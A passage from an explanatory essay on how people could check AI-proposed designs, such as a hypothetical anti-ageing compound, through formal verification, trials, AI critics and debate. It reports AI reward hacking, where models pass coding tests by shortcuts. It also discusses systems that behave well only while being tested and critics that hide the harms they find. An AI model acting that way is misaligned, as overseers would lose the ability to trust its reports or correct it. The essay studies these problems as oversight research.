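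People still have to read what the computer has proved. Someone who heard only that "Navier–Stokes blows up" could easily confuse the two results, which differ in whether the force *f* may be nonzero. The definitions matter as much. If the formal definition of a force allowed *f* to become infinite, blow-up would be no surprise, since an infinite push can produce an infinite speed. If the definition of a starting flow allowed infinite energy, there would be easy examples that do not answer the question mathematicians were asking. In either case the checker would accept the proof, because every step would be correct. Readers also need to check that the proof adds no assumptions of its own.

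The definitions and the statement of the theorem are short enough for people to read carefully. Mathematicians also had a good idea of what these should contain, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offered a prize for solving the problem, published an exact statement of it in 2000. No institute has published an equally exact definition of drug safety.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proof from mathematics to the physical world. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's output would affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the output meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right.

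They argue for this because testing alone can miss serious failures. They point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, and users still got around its safety measures within a day. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

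For the ageing compound, the world model would describe the human body. The specification might require that the compound not raise any patient's risk of death in any year by more than one in 100,000. The verifier would look for a proof covering every patient the model describes, including all 1.1 trillion combinations of the 40 conditions. If it found a proof, and the model and specification were good enough, the ministry could license the compound even though nobody understood it.

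The specification in this example covers only death, so a compound that left everyone blind would meet it. The ministry could add blindness, but the specification might still omit other harms. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and hard to define formally, and warn that a measure which tracks harm well in ordinary cases may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. They suggest using AI systems to propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two specifications conflict. This could help people notice omissions such as blindness.

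The world model could also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is poisonous to people, because that depends on facts about human cells that do not follow from the laws of physics alone. Researchers have to learn those facts by observation. If nobody has observed how the compound causes tumours, the model may omit that process, and the proof could then be valid for the model even though the compound causes tumours in people.

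Small errors in the model add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps, then the guarantee holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

If the model of the body had a 0.1% chance of error each month, the guarantee would have a 99.9% chance of holding for the first month, but only about a 70% chance of holding for thirty years (360 months).

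Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used tool for testing software, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that formal verification doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. One proposal would require machines that make DNA to prove that each sequence is safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

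Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the worry about models. A model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee is weaker where knowledge is poor. It can also avoid forecasting what nobody can predict. For instance, it need not predict whether patients will remember their pills if the proof covers every pattern from taking none to taking twice the dose. Finally, every approach to safety depends on some beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

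They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. That seems right, but people might still be unable to check such a model. If the AI system supplied a model of the body containing ten million equations, many of them about processes unknown to biologists, the ministry could not understand the model any more than it could the compound. Having the model might still be worthwhile, since biologists could test its predictions about thousands of known drugs. But the ministry would then be relying on tests again, and using the proof to extend their results to untested cases.

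### Asking for designs that are easy to check

Websites avoid some of these difficulties by limiting what users can post. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that most sites do not let users post web-page code, because it is hard to verify that the code is harmless. They instead offer a simple set of formatting marks, with which users can do much less damage. The site gives up some flexibility but no longer has to verify users' code.

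Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar plan for AI. People would use a powerful AI system to write ordinary programs for narrow tasks, together with proofs about what the programs do, and then use those programs instead of the AI system. A neural network contains billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, and Hatfield-Dodds considers even a small language model far too large for present verification tools. A program written for a narrow task can be structured to make the proof easy, like the last step in the drug pump.

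AI systems are getting good at writing code that can be formally verified. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training a model with rewards from a program verifier. The model's success rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on new problems from DafnyBench, a set of tasks in a programming language with a built-in verifier, and from 56.3% to 100% on another benchmark. The training also included a separate audit that could override the verifier's result. A safeguard of this kind makes sense because a program can pass verification when its specification requires almost nothing.

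People would still have to write or check the specification. Wentworth points out that formally specifying what a program should do can take as much work as writing the program. This is less of an obstacle for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that provably cannot make certain dangerous pathogens. A machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof could show that it never skips the comparison. That property is much easier to state and prove than "safe for humans", but it doesn't protect against pathogens that aren't on the list.

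Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of having AI write verified software, but doubts that such software can replace more general systems, because ordinary programs will not match machine learning at the tasks it does best. People will therefore keep using both. Somebody will also ask the powerful AI that writes the programs to choose actions directly, and connect its answers to a robot.

Narrow programs would help the ministry manage prescriptions of the compound. The system could write a program that works out each patient's dose from their weight, kidney function and other medicines. A proof could show that the program never exceeds a stated limit and never prescribes the compound alongside a drug on a stated list. But the proof wouldn't show that the limit and the list are correct, and if nobody knows what dose is dangerous, the limit will be a guess.

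The compound is not a program, and nobody can redesign the human body to make proofs about it easier. The ministry could ask for a different compound that is easier to check, perhaps one that the body breaks down within a day into substances doctors already know. Such a compound might be less beneficial, or the system might find that none halts ageing. Asking would still be worthwhile, because the first compound the system proposed might not be the only one that would work.

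### Passing the check and doing the job

Any check people can carry out is a substitute for what they want to know. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, argues that this has become the main difficulty in training AI systems to write software. Producing a complicated program is now fairly easy, but reliably verifying that it does what its user intended is harder. People often do not know everything they want from a program until they see one that gets something wrong. Training makes the problem worse, because a model rewarded for passing a check learns to exploit any difference between passing it and doing the job.

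The Qwen Team measured this on three sets of real programming problems, where a model succeeds if its repair passes a set of tests. Some attempts passed by using shortcuts, such as looking up the repair that human programmers had published. After ordinary training, an average of 28.57% of attempts passed the tests and used a shortcut that the researchers' monitor recognised. When the researchers penalised those shortcuts during training, that figure fell to 0.56%, and the share of attempts that passed without a recognised shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

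These improvements are large, but the same kind of monitor was used both to apply the penalties and to measure the results, so a shortcut it did not detect would count as honest success. The researchers kept inspecting new attempts and adding to the monitor's list. They expect this work to continue as long as models improve, and conclude that no fixed check will remain good enough.

People can at least make a check harder to pass by accident or by cheating. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write software over long periods, includes a task to work out the layout of web pages. One value is correct for most parts of a page, so a program that always gave that value would appear to do well. The benchmark therefore gives credit for a part only if all its layout values are right. Another task is to build a program that runs other programs. Some of the test programs are supposed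 to stop with an error, which catches a submission that runs everything to the end.

A careless check on the ageing compound could have the same weakness. As with the elixirs, a sugar pill would pass if the check covered only whether most patients were still alive a few years later. The ministry would need to look for results that only a drug that slowed ageing could produce.

A system can find bad designs that pass a check without intending to cheat. Suppose it considers a million compounds, of which one in 100,000 is both safe and effective, and the ministry's checks accept every good compound and wrongly accept one bad compound in a thousand. About ten good compounds would pass, along with about a thousand bad ones, so a compound that passed would have only about a 1% chance of being good. A system that understood biology well would do much better by starting with more promising compounds,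 but only if it was looking for compounds that were good for patients, not just ones that would pass.

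## Judging a design by testing it

A test uses the design itself, so it can reveal effects that nobody thought to put in a specification. If the ageing compound made volunteers deaf, the ministry would find out even if nobody had planned to test hearing. The third premise of the pessimistic argument is that tests and proofs leave important harms unchecked. How far this is true of tests depends mainly on how common a harm is and how soon it appears.

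### Benefits without a known mechanism

The German company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and patients could tell within hours whether it had eased a headache. They were right that it worked, though nobody knew how until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever.

They were slower to learn about one of its harms. In the early 1980s, studies linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare disease that damages the brain and liver of children recovering from flu or chickenpox. US doctors reported 555 cases in the peak year, around 1980, but no more than 36 a year from 1987, after officials had warned parents. No one had predicted the problem from Vane's discovery. Doctors can therefore understand how a drug works and still miss one of its harms, so the ministry should not compare the compound with an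 imaginary drug whose effects doctors know completely.

People can also test whether an AI system helps them even if they can't follow its reasoning. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's breast X-rays. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The AI program sent each examination to either one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer got a correct all-clear. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

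The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, or 12% fewer. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces these cancers. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI was not much worse, and had set the limit in advance at 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval, 18%, was just under that limit.

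The detection rates are shares of all the cancers found, either at screening or in the interval afterwards. Based on those percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is 76 more with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the other 65 may reflect chance. Some would probably have surfaced after the two years, and finding those early may well have helped. Others might never have made anyone ill, in which case those women had treatment they did not need. The trial did not compare deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years.

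The ministry could run a similar trial of the compound even if no pharmacologist understood how it worked, and the benefit might be easy to see. An adult's yearly risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years. If volunteers began taking the compound at 80 and it halted ageing, after eight years their death rate would be about half that of an untreated group.

### Hardware that nobody can explain

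Engineers already use some designs that they cannot fully explain, because a computer found them by trial and error. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes an early example, a circuit that Adrian Thompson produced on a reconfigurable chip in the 1990s. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone using 100 simple logic cells and no clock, which many people thought was impossible.

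Thompson's program started with 50 random settings of the cells. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored how differently the circuit responded to the two pitches. It then built the next generation from the better settings, with some mixing and random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

Only 32 of the cells affected how well the circuit worked. Several of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. They probably influenced neighbouring cells through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. Someone who had inspected the wiring diagram would have removed them as useless.

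The circuit had also adapted to the conditions of its test. It worked over the 10-degree range of chip temperatures during the experiment, but made mistakes when Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another circuit from the same population worked almost perfectly there. Thompson proposed testing future circuits on about ten chips from different batches, each at a different temperature.

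NASA sent a design of this kind into space. Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, describe two programs that evolved antennas for three small satellites. Engineers built the best antenna from each program, and both performed better than the one the mission's contractor had designed by hand. According to NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the requirements changed during testing, and within a month the team had evolved, built and tested new antennas. One of these flew in March 2006. It looks like a bent paper clip, and engineers could measure its signal without knowing why each bend was where it was. The programs had also simulated manufacturing errors and scored antennas on their worse results, so the winner was less likely to depend on perfect conditions.

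A more recent case concerns the radio chips in phones and car radar. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes how Vinay Chenna, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, divides a chip's metal layers into tiny pixels. A program adds or removes metal at random, simulates the result and keeps the changes that help. A factory has made the chips, and they perform better than conventional ones. Neither Chenna nor his supervisor, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, can explain why the layouts work. *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, in The Engineer, reports on similar research at Princeton that uses deep learning. Kaushik Sengupta, who leads that research, says of his team's chips, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better".

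The evidence is weaker when nobody has built the design, because a simulation can miss flaws that nobody thought to include. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a program to search for better detectors of gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding black holes produce. They found about 50 layouts that performed better in simulation than an optimised version of a planned human design. When they simplified three of these for closer study, they calculated that the designs with short, light cavities would suffer far too much noise from heat in the mirrors, an effect the original search had left out. They had to lengthen the cavities and optimise again.

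People eventually understand some of these designs. Adhikari's team took months to understand one of the detectors and found that it probably used a noise-reduction principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier (Quanta Magazine, *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*). Krenn's group used software to design an experiment that entangles particles of light with no shared past. Krenn was at first convinced that the design was wrong, but a team in China built it in 2024 and it worked. Krenn reports in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) that understanding such a solution usually takes weeks.

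These cases are good evidence against any rule that people should use only what they understand. But an antenna has to meet only a short list of requirements, and engineers can test it against them in a few days. If a radio chip fails, they can throw it away and make another. The ministry has neither advantage with the compound.

### No serious harm among 30,000 people

Suppose 30,000 people take the compound for three years and none of them suffers a serious harm. The ministry cannot conclude that the risk is zero, but it can work out how large the risk might still be. If each person has a probability *p* of being harmed, the probability that none of *n* people is harmed is

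(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance of seeing no cases falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true risk were higher, a trial with no cases would be even less likely. Drug regulators use this shortcut, called the rule of three, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces in the medical literature to 1975.

For 30,000 people, the upper limit is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If a billion people then took the compound, a risk that high would mean 100,000 people harmed. The true number could be zero, since 1 in 10,000 is only the highest risk reasonably consistent with the result. To lower the limit to 1,000 people in a billion, the ministry would need a trial of 3 million people with no cases.

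The rule also applies to smaller groups within a trial. If 1% of people carry a certain gene, the trial would include about 300 carriers, and the limit for them would be 1 in 100. The trial would set no limit for people with a combination of conditions that none of the volunteers had.

Real trials are messier because people fall ill and die whether or not they take a new drug. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* concerns an inhaled painkiller that might damage the liver. The researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients, enough to put an upper limit of 2.4 per 1,000 on the estimated risk if none had liver problems. But they expected about 16 patients to have such problems anyway, so they added comparison groups of people who had not taken the drug.

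The same difficulty makes the figure of 1 in 10,000 optimistic for common harms. Suppose 4 in every 1,000 volunteers would die in an ordinary year. About 360 of the 30,000 would then die during the trial whatever they took, and chance could easily make that total differ by 50 from that of an untreated group of the same size. Researchers might not notice if the compound caused 30 extra fatal heart attacks. That would be a risk of 1 in 1,000, or a million deaths among a billion users. Doctors would have a better chance of noticing 30 cases of a very rare disease.

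### Harms that appear after the trial

When a study reports "no serious adverse effects", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. More patients cannot make up for too short a trial. If the compound causes tumours after twenty years, a three-year trial will not find them, even if a million people take part and provide three million years of combined experience.

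Researchers could look for early signs, such as damaged DNA, but they would have to know which signs mattered. They could also give the compound to mice, which live only two or three years, and watch them until they die. This would reveal some slow harms but miss any that depend on human biology or take longer than a mouse's life to appear.

Leaded petrol caused harm that was slow and thinly spread. American companies began selling it in 1923 because the lead made engines run more smoothly. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that no laboratory test could have revealed the problem, because a test would have had to run for decades on a large scale. Public use of the petrol effectively served as that test. Lead harms children's brains, but it might lower a child's IQ score by only a few points, which no parent or doctor could notice in a single child. Researchers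 had to compare groups of children with more and less lead in their bodies, and they had no convincing results from such comparisons until the 1970s.

But people had reason to suspect leaded petrol. They had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and several doctors objected to the new fuel in 1925. The US Surgeon General appointed a committee, which examined about 250 men, including drivers and garage workers, and reported within months that there were no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that conditions might change if the fuel came into wide use, and recommended further study. The committee was right to worry, but its test was too small and short to settle the question. People might not even think to worry about the compound, because they would have nothing like the long experience they had with lead.

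### When trial and error fails

Most engineers make progress by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Wentworth thinks that people would probably survive advanced AI if they could handle it this way, so the dangerous cases are those where this method fails. It can fail because the first mistake permanently prevents another try, or because nobody notices the mistake.

A sudden jump in an AI system's abilities could cause the first kind of breakdown, since people would have to get the new system's design right the first time. So could a drug that most adults were taking before its fatal effects appeared.

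Wentworth illustrates the second kind with a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers can earn the money by fixing errors or by making the program fail without reporting anything. If they do the latter, the dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have as much trouble as before and the executive no longer knows what to fix. Wentworth thinks training an AI system on human approval has the same fault, because it rewards the system both for solving problems and for making them harder to see. People can also miss a problem because they never thought to look for it, as with the fusion generator.

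Wentworth considers the objection that organisations create incentives like the executive's all the time and humanity is still here. He answers that humanity has survived only because it was hard to wipe out with 20th-century technology. That seems a fair answer about extinction. But in giving it, Wentworth also concedes that people have usually survived their hidden problems and corrected many of them, as they did with leaded petrol after about fifty years.

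Sometimes the test is dangerous. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord who watches an enemy run water through a heap of dung, then mix what comes out with coal and brimstone. The lord knows nothing about gunpowder, and the procedure looks no more dangerous to him than a religious ceremony. If an AI adviser told him that the powder would explode, he could check only by making some. He would have to follow instructions he did not understand from an adviser he had no reason to trust.

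The lord would do better to have someone light a thimbleful of the powder from a long way off. Many designs can first be tested on a small scale this way. The ministry could begin by giving a tiny dose to a few volunteers, as drug companies do now. But nobody can safely run a small test of a microbe that spreads by itself, and the lord could not have learned from a thimbleful of powder what a barrel could do to his castle.

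### What caution costs

People have several ways to keep a failure small enough to survive, most of which take time. One is staged release. Suppose governments allowed 30,000 people to take the compound at first and raised the number tenfold every three years. It would reach 300 million after twelve years and a billion after fifteen. At each stage doctors could detect rarer harms than before, but only harms that appeared within three years. If the compound caused tumours after twenty years, a billion people would be taking it when the first cases appeared. Waiting twenty years at every stage would avoid this, but reaching a billion people would then take a century.

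The ministry could compromise by waiting once, until the first 30,000 people had taken the compound for twenty years. About 60 million people die in the world each year. If the compound would prevent even a tenth of those deaths, twenty years of waiting would mean 120 million preventable deaths. But if a billion people took it at once and it killed them all after twenty years, waiting would have saved most of them. On these figures, waiting saves lives on average if the chance of such a disaster is more than about one in ten. The ministry cannot learn from the three-year trial whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million. I would also give the disaster more weight than its death count alone, because losing an eighth of humanity would do damage beyond the deaths themselves.

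The ministry could reduce the loss by offering the compound first to people over 80. Most of them would otherwise die within twenty years, so a harm that takes that long to appear would matter little to them compared with what they could gain. If the compound worked, they would also live long enough for others to see its effects in year twenty. Young people might react differently, though, and nobody would learn how the compound affects the children of people who have taken it.

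Reversibility helps if people can stop taking the compound and its effects wear off, but not if a tumour has already started to grow. To find out whether stopping works, researchers would have to treat volunteers for some years, withdraw the compound and follow them for several more, which could double the length of a trial.

Monitoring after approval does not delay anyone's treatment, but the warning may come late. If 50 million people began taking the compound each year, a billion would have taken it after twenty years. Even modest studies take years. The methoxyflurane researchers allowed two years to collect data on 1,250 patients, and the Swedish trial took nearly five years from its first participant to publication.

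Monitoring also needs a comparison group, because doctors cannot otherwise tell which illnesses the compound caused. Some people would have to go without it for twenty years while their neighbours stopped ageing. Many would refuse to take part or would obtain the compound secretly, and those who stayed in the group would suffer most of the harm from the delay. Governments could instead introduce the compound in different regions at different times, which would spread the harm more evenly but make the comparison less exact.

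### When the designer knows the test

All these calculations assume that people outside a trial respond much like those in it. This assumption is less reliable when the designer used the test to choose the design.

For example, Krenn and colleagues wanted designs for gravitational-wave detectors that were sensitive across a range of frequencies, but their program could calculate the sensitivity at only a limited number of points. When they used fewer than 100, the program tended to find designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity exactly at those points and poor performance between them, because this was an easy way to get high scores. Thompson had a similar problem when an early version of his scoring gave a little credit to circuits that just copied the input to the output, and the search got stuck on them.

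An AI system trained to propose drugs that do well in three-year trials could go wrong in the same way. It would learn to avoid harms that appear within three years, but its training would not reward it for avoiding later ones, and it might favour compounds that delay a harm over compounds that never cause it. Trials also often exclude groups such as pregnant women, so the system's scores would teach it little about harm to them.

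Testers can make the test harder to anticipate. Krenn and colleagues could check a finished design at frequencies the program never used. The ministry could wait until the system's choice of compound is final, then choose at random which organs to examine and which kinds of patient to include. Random choices like these work even against a designer who wants to cheat, as long as the designer cannot predict them and the trial could detect the harm.

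Testing the AI designer is harder than testing the compound it designs, because the AI may recognise a test. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) replies to Wentworth by asking whether a very careful team could improve a roughly human-level AI system, step by step, until it reliably accepted correction. The essay gives this about an 11% chance of success, and argues that behaviour is some evidence of what an agent wants. For instance, if a beaver tries to build a dam over a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water, we learn something about why it builds dams. But the beaver does not know it is being studied. An AI system that did know could behave well just for the test, and testers might fail to convince it that nobody was watching. In the discussion of the essay, Wentworth answered that people who rely on such indirect measures are usually not measuring what they think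 they are.

The ministry faces a simpler version of the problem. It can keep its choice of organs and patients secret, but any system clever enough to design the compound could work out that the ministry will have to decide within a few years, because people are dying while it waits.

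## Using AI systems to help people check AI work

The ministry could ask a second AI system to look for harms that a three-year trial would miss. According to the fifth premise of the pessimistic argument, the ministry would then need some reason to trust the second system too. But people would need to trust that system if it reported finding no harm, not if it described a harm they could confirm for themselves.

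### Confirming a flaw that someone else found

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike considers a language model that writes an entire code base. People would miss many of the bugs. But if another model identifies a faulty line and an input that makes the program fail, a programmer can run the program on that input to check.

Leike and colleagues tested whether critiques written by an AI model help people find flaws in summaries. A model wrote some of the summaries, people wrote others, and people planted subtle flaws in a third set. Readers found more flaws in all three kinds when they could see the critiques. Leike described the effect as still fairly subtle, and noted that the flaws people plant may not be very hard to find.

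A critic might warn the ministry that the compound will stop the hearts of patients who carry a certain gene. Pharmacologists could grow heart cells with that gene, add the compound and watch. If the cells stopped beating, the ministry would have good evidence of a harm nobody had thought of, even if the critic was thoroughly untrustworthy. If they kept beating, it would have lost a few weeks. (A dishonest critic could still do damage by sending thousands of false warnings, which would delay a good drug or bury a true warning among them.)

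Silence is harder to interpret. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a probability *h* that the compound has a serious hidden harm, and the critic has a chance *d* of finding such a harm if it exists. If the critic finds nothing, the probability of a hidden harm falls to

*h*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *hd*)

If *h* is 50% and the critic finds and reports 90% of harms, its silence lowers the probability of harm to about 9%. If it finds and reports only 10%, the probability is still about 47%. A critic that hides the harms it finds has a *d* of zero, so its silence leaves the probability at 50%.

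The ministry therefore needs an estimate of *d*. To get one, Leike suggests taking real answers, planting flaws in some of them, and showing each reviewer either the original or the flawed version. If reviewers with an AI assistant find more of the planted flaws than reviewers without one, the assistant helps. The ministry could give its critic the early data on a few hundred old drugs, some of which regulators later withdrew. But the critic might recognise the famous drugs, and its score would only show how well it finds the kinds of harm that people already know about.

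Some warnings are hard to confirm. Leike's example is a bug that nobody can demonstrate without writing a complicated test, so people need another assistant to check the test. Leike imagines building up this help in levels, where people train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, use it to judge harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and repeat. It is hard to know when to trust the assistant, because a system might detect that its overseers can't judge a task and then act without regard for what they want. Leike also doubts that human institutions do well at the higher levels, and wonders whether anyone has a good way to tell which economic policies are right.

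### How a debate narrows a dispute

An AI critic has more reason to point out mistakes if it is competing with the system whose work it reviews. *AI safety via debate* (Irving et al., 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The judge picks the winner, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how two AI systems could debate a large change that one of them has submitted to a program. The reviewing system claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes a step that relies on a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the documentation is for a different version from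 the one in use. The judge looks up the version number and decides the debate without reading the rest of the program.

Irving and colleagues also use the example of counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose a debater called Alice claims there are 169, and her opponent, Bob, knows this is wrong. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 169, so at least one of them must be wrong. She might give the correct figure of 95 for the numbers up to 500, and 74 for the rest, which is one too many. Bob challenges the 74, and Alice then has to split that half in the same way.

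After at most ten rounds, a single number is left. If it is 799, Alice has to claim that 799 is prime, and Bob replies that it is 17 × 47. The judge can check this by multiplying, without counting any primes. If Alice had given the right total, she could have answered every challenge truthfully, and Bob could not have won.

Each round halves the range, so the number of rounds grows slowly as the range gets larger. It takes 30 rounds for primes up to a billion and about 330 for primes up to a 100-digit number, although nobody could go through all those numbers one by one.

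Irving and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for a judge whose time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, the judge can settle the questions in the class P, or those in NP if someone supplies evidence. If the judge instead watches a debate in which both sides play optimally and the number of rounds is limited in the same way, the judge can settle the questions in PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no questions that a computer could answer with its memory also limited in this way, however long it took. One example is whether Black wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both players play perfectly.

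The judge may not have to read much of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of places in the transcript a judge has to look at need only grow with the logarithm of the problem's size. Making the problem a thousand times larger therefore adds only a fixed amount of reading.

This striking result depends on assumptions that the ministry could not take for granted. It assumes that the debaters play optimally, which may take unlimited computing power. To pick the correct half of a range to challenge, Bob has to know how many primes are in it, and with 100-digit numbers no real computer could count them directly. The judge also has to decide the last small claim correctly. This is easy when the claim is a multiplication, but a debate about the compound might end in a dispute over whether a protein that biologists have never seen behaves as Alice describes.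 A laboratory could settle some of these disputes. But if neither debater has evidence about what happens to patients in year thirty, the debate can't produce it.

### Flaws that neither side can find

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops the assumption of unlimited computing power. In its version, a debater with the correct answer can win with a practical amount of computation. The drawback, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, is that the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form people could judge. For a computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece works, including answers to any plausible criticism.

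Debates that examine only one small part of an argument avoid this work, but a dishonest debater can exploit them. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can quickly test whether the number is prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. He therefore knows one of Alice's thousand claims is false but has no practical way to find out which. If he picks one at random, he will almost certainly pick a true one, and Alice will win.

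Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Alice doesn't have to know where the flaw is either, because she only has to break an easy question into parts too hard for anyone to settle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the problem arose naturally in earlier experiments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. In the example, Bob could show the judge his test, but a dispute about a drug might have no similar test.

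Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to prevent this. Alice still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob now gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to choose one of the probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

With the 600-digit number, Bob could say that each range has a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. This is a fair estimate if one range in a thousand contains a factor and nobody knows which. Alice cannot show that any particular figure is wrong, because she doesn't know either, so her trick fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this in general, at least on average, with not much more computation than Alice uses. (They also corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined one of the conditions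 wrongly.)

The method rejects some correct arguments. If the number is prime, all thousand of Alice's claims are true, but Bob can still give each one a probability of 99.9%. His error on any one claim is too small for Alice to gain much by challenging it, yet a thousand small doubts are enough to undermine the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument unstable if slight changes in the probabilities of its parts can overturn the whole. Their method rejects unstable arguments, so an honest Alice has to find a stable one, such as a large set of tests that together make it likely that a program works, even if Bob has doubts about each test.

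It seems reasonable to distrust an argument that needs a thousand uncertain steps to be exactly right, but there may be no other way to argue that the compound is safe. If Alice argues that it does no harm in each of a thousand types of patient, one mistake is enough to make her conclusion false. The ministry would probably have to reject the compound, which is a safe decision if the compound is bad but would lead to many deaths if it is good.

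### Experiments with human judges

In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues tested debate with human debaters and judges. The judges answered difficult questions about a story they had not read. In some sessions, two people who had the story argued for different answers and showed the judge short quotations from it. In others, a single consultant argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing a consultant.

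The judges in that experiment could assume that the story contained a definite answer and that the quotations were real. The debaters were also human, so they were probably not much cleverer than the judges. Later experiments used AI models as the advisers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants. The researchers had told the consultants to argue for a wrong answer half the time, so the judges became less accurate as the consultants improved.

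Recchia and colleagues thought these experiments left out an important difficulty. A real judge usually knows which answer the AI system would give and expects it to be right, because people wouldn't use the system otherwise. The judge may then give too much weight to anything that supports that answer, which is the confirmation bias mentioned in the paper's title.

Researchers recruited 192 people online and gave them questions with two possible answers, chosen to be hard for anyone without specialist knowledge. An older model, GPT-4, answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the researchers told participants that it was usually but not always right. Participants gave a probability for each answer, talked to the model and then gave new probabilities. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which the researchers hoped would make them consider that the model might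 be wrong.

Reading both sides helped people when the model was wrong, but gave them no advantage overall. For example, if the model is wrong on a quarter of the questions, a 12-percentage-point gain in people's accuracy on those is cancelled out by a 4-point loss on the rest. The trade might still be worthwhile for the ministry, because approving a deadly drug could be much worse than rejecting a good one.

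In a second study, participants read long answers from the same model and checked them by searching online. One group also got advice from the model on how to research its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. So a minister who spent a week reading about the compound might feel better informed but be no better at spotting a mistake.

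An earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022 gave more hopeful results. People who talked to a model answered questions better than either people or the model could alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. This works well as long as people know some things the model doesn't. It wouldn't help with the compound, because the system that designed it would know almost everything the pharmacologists did.

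All these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, because they needed the answers to score the judges. Nobody can run the same experiments on questions that no human can answer.

### When the overseer is much weaker

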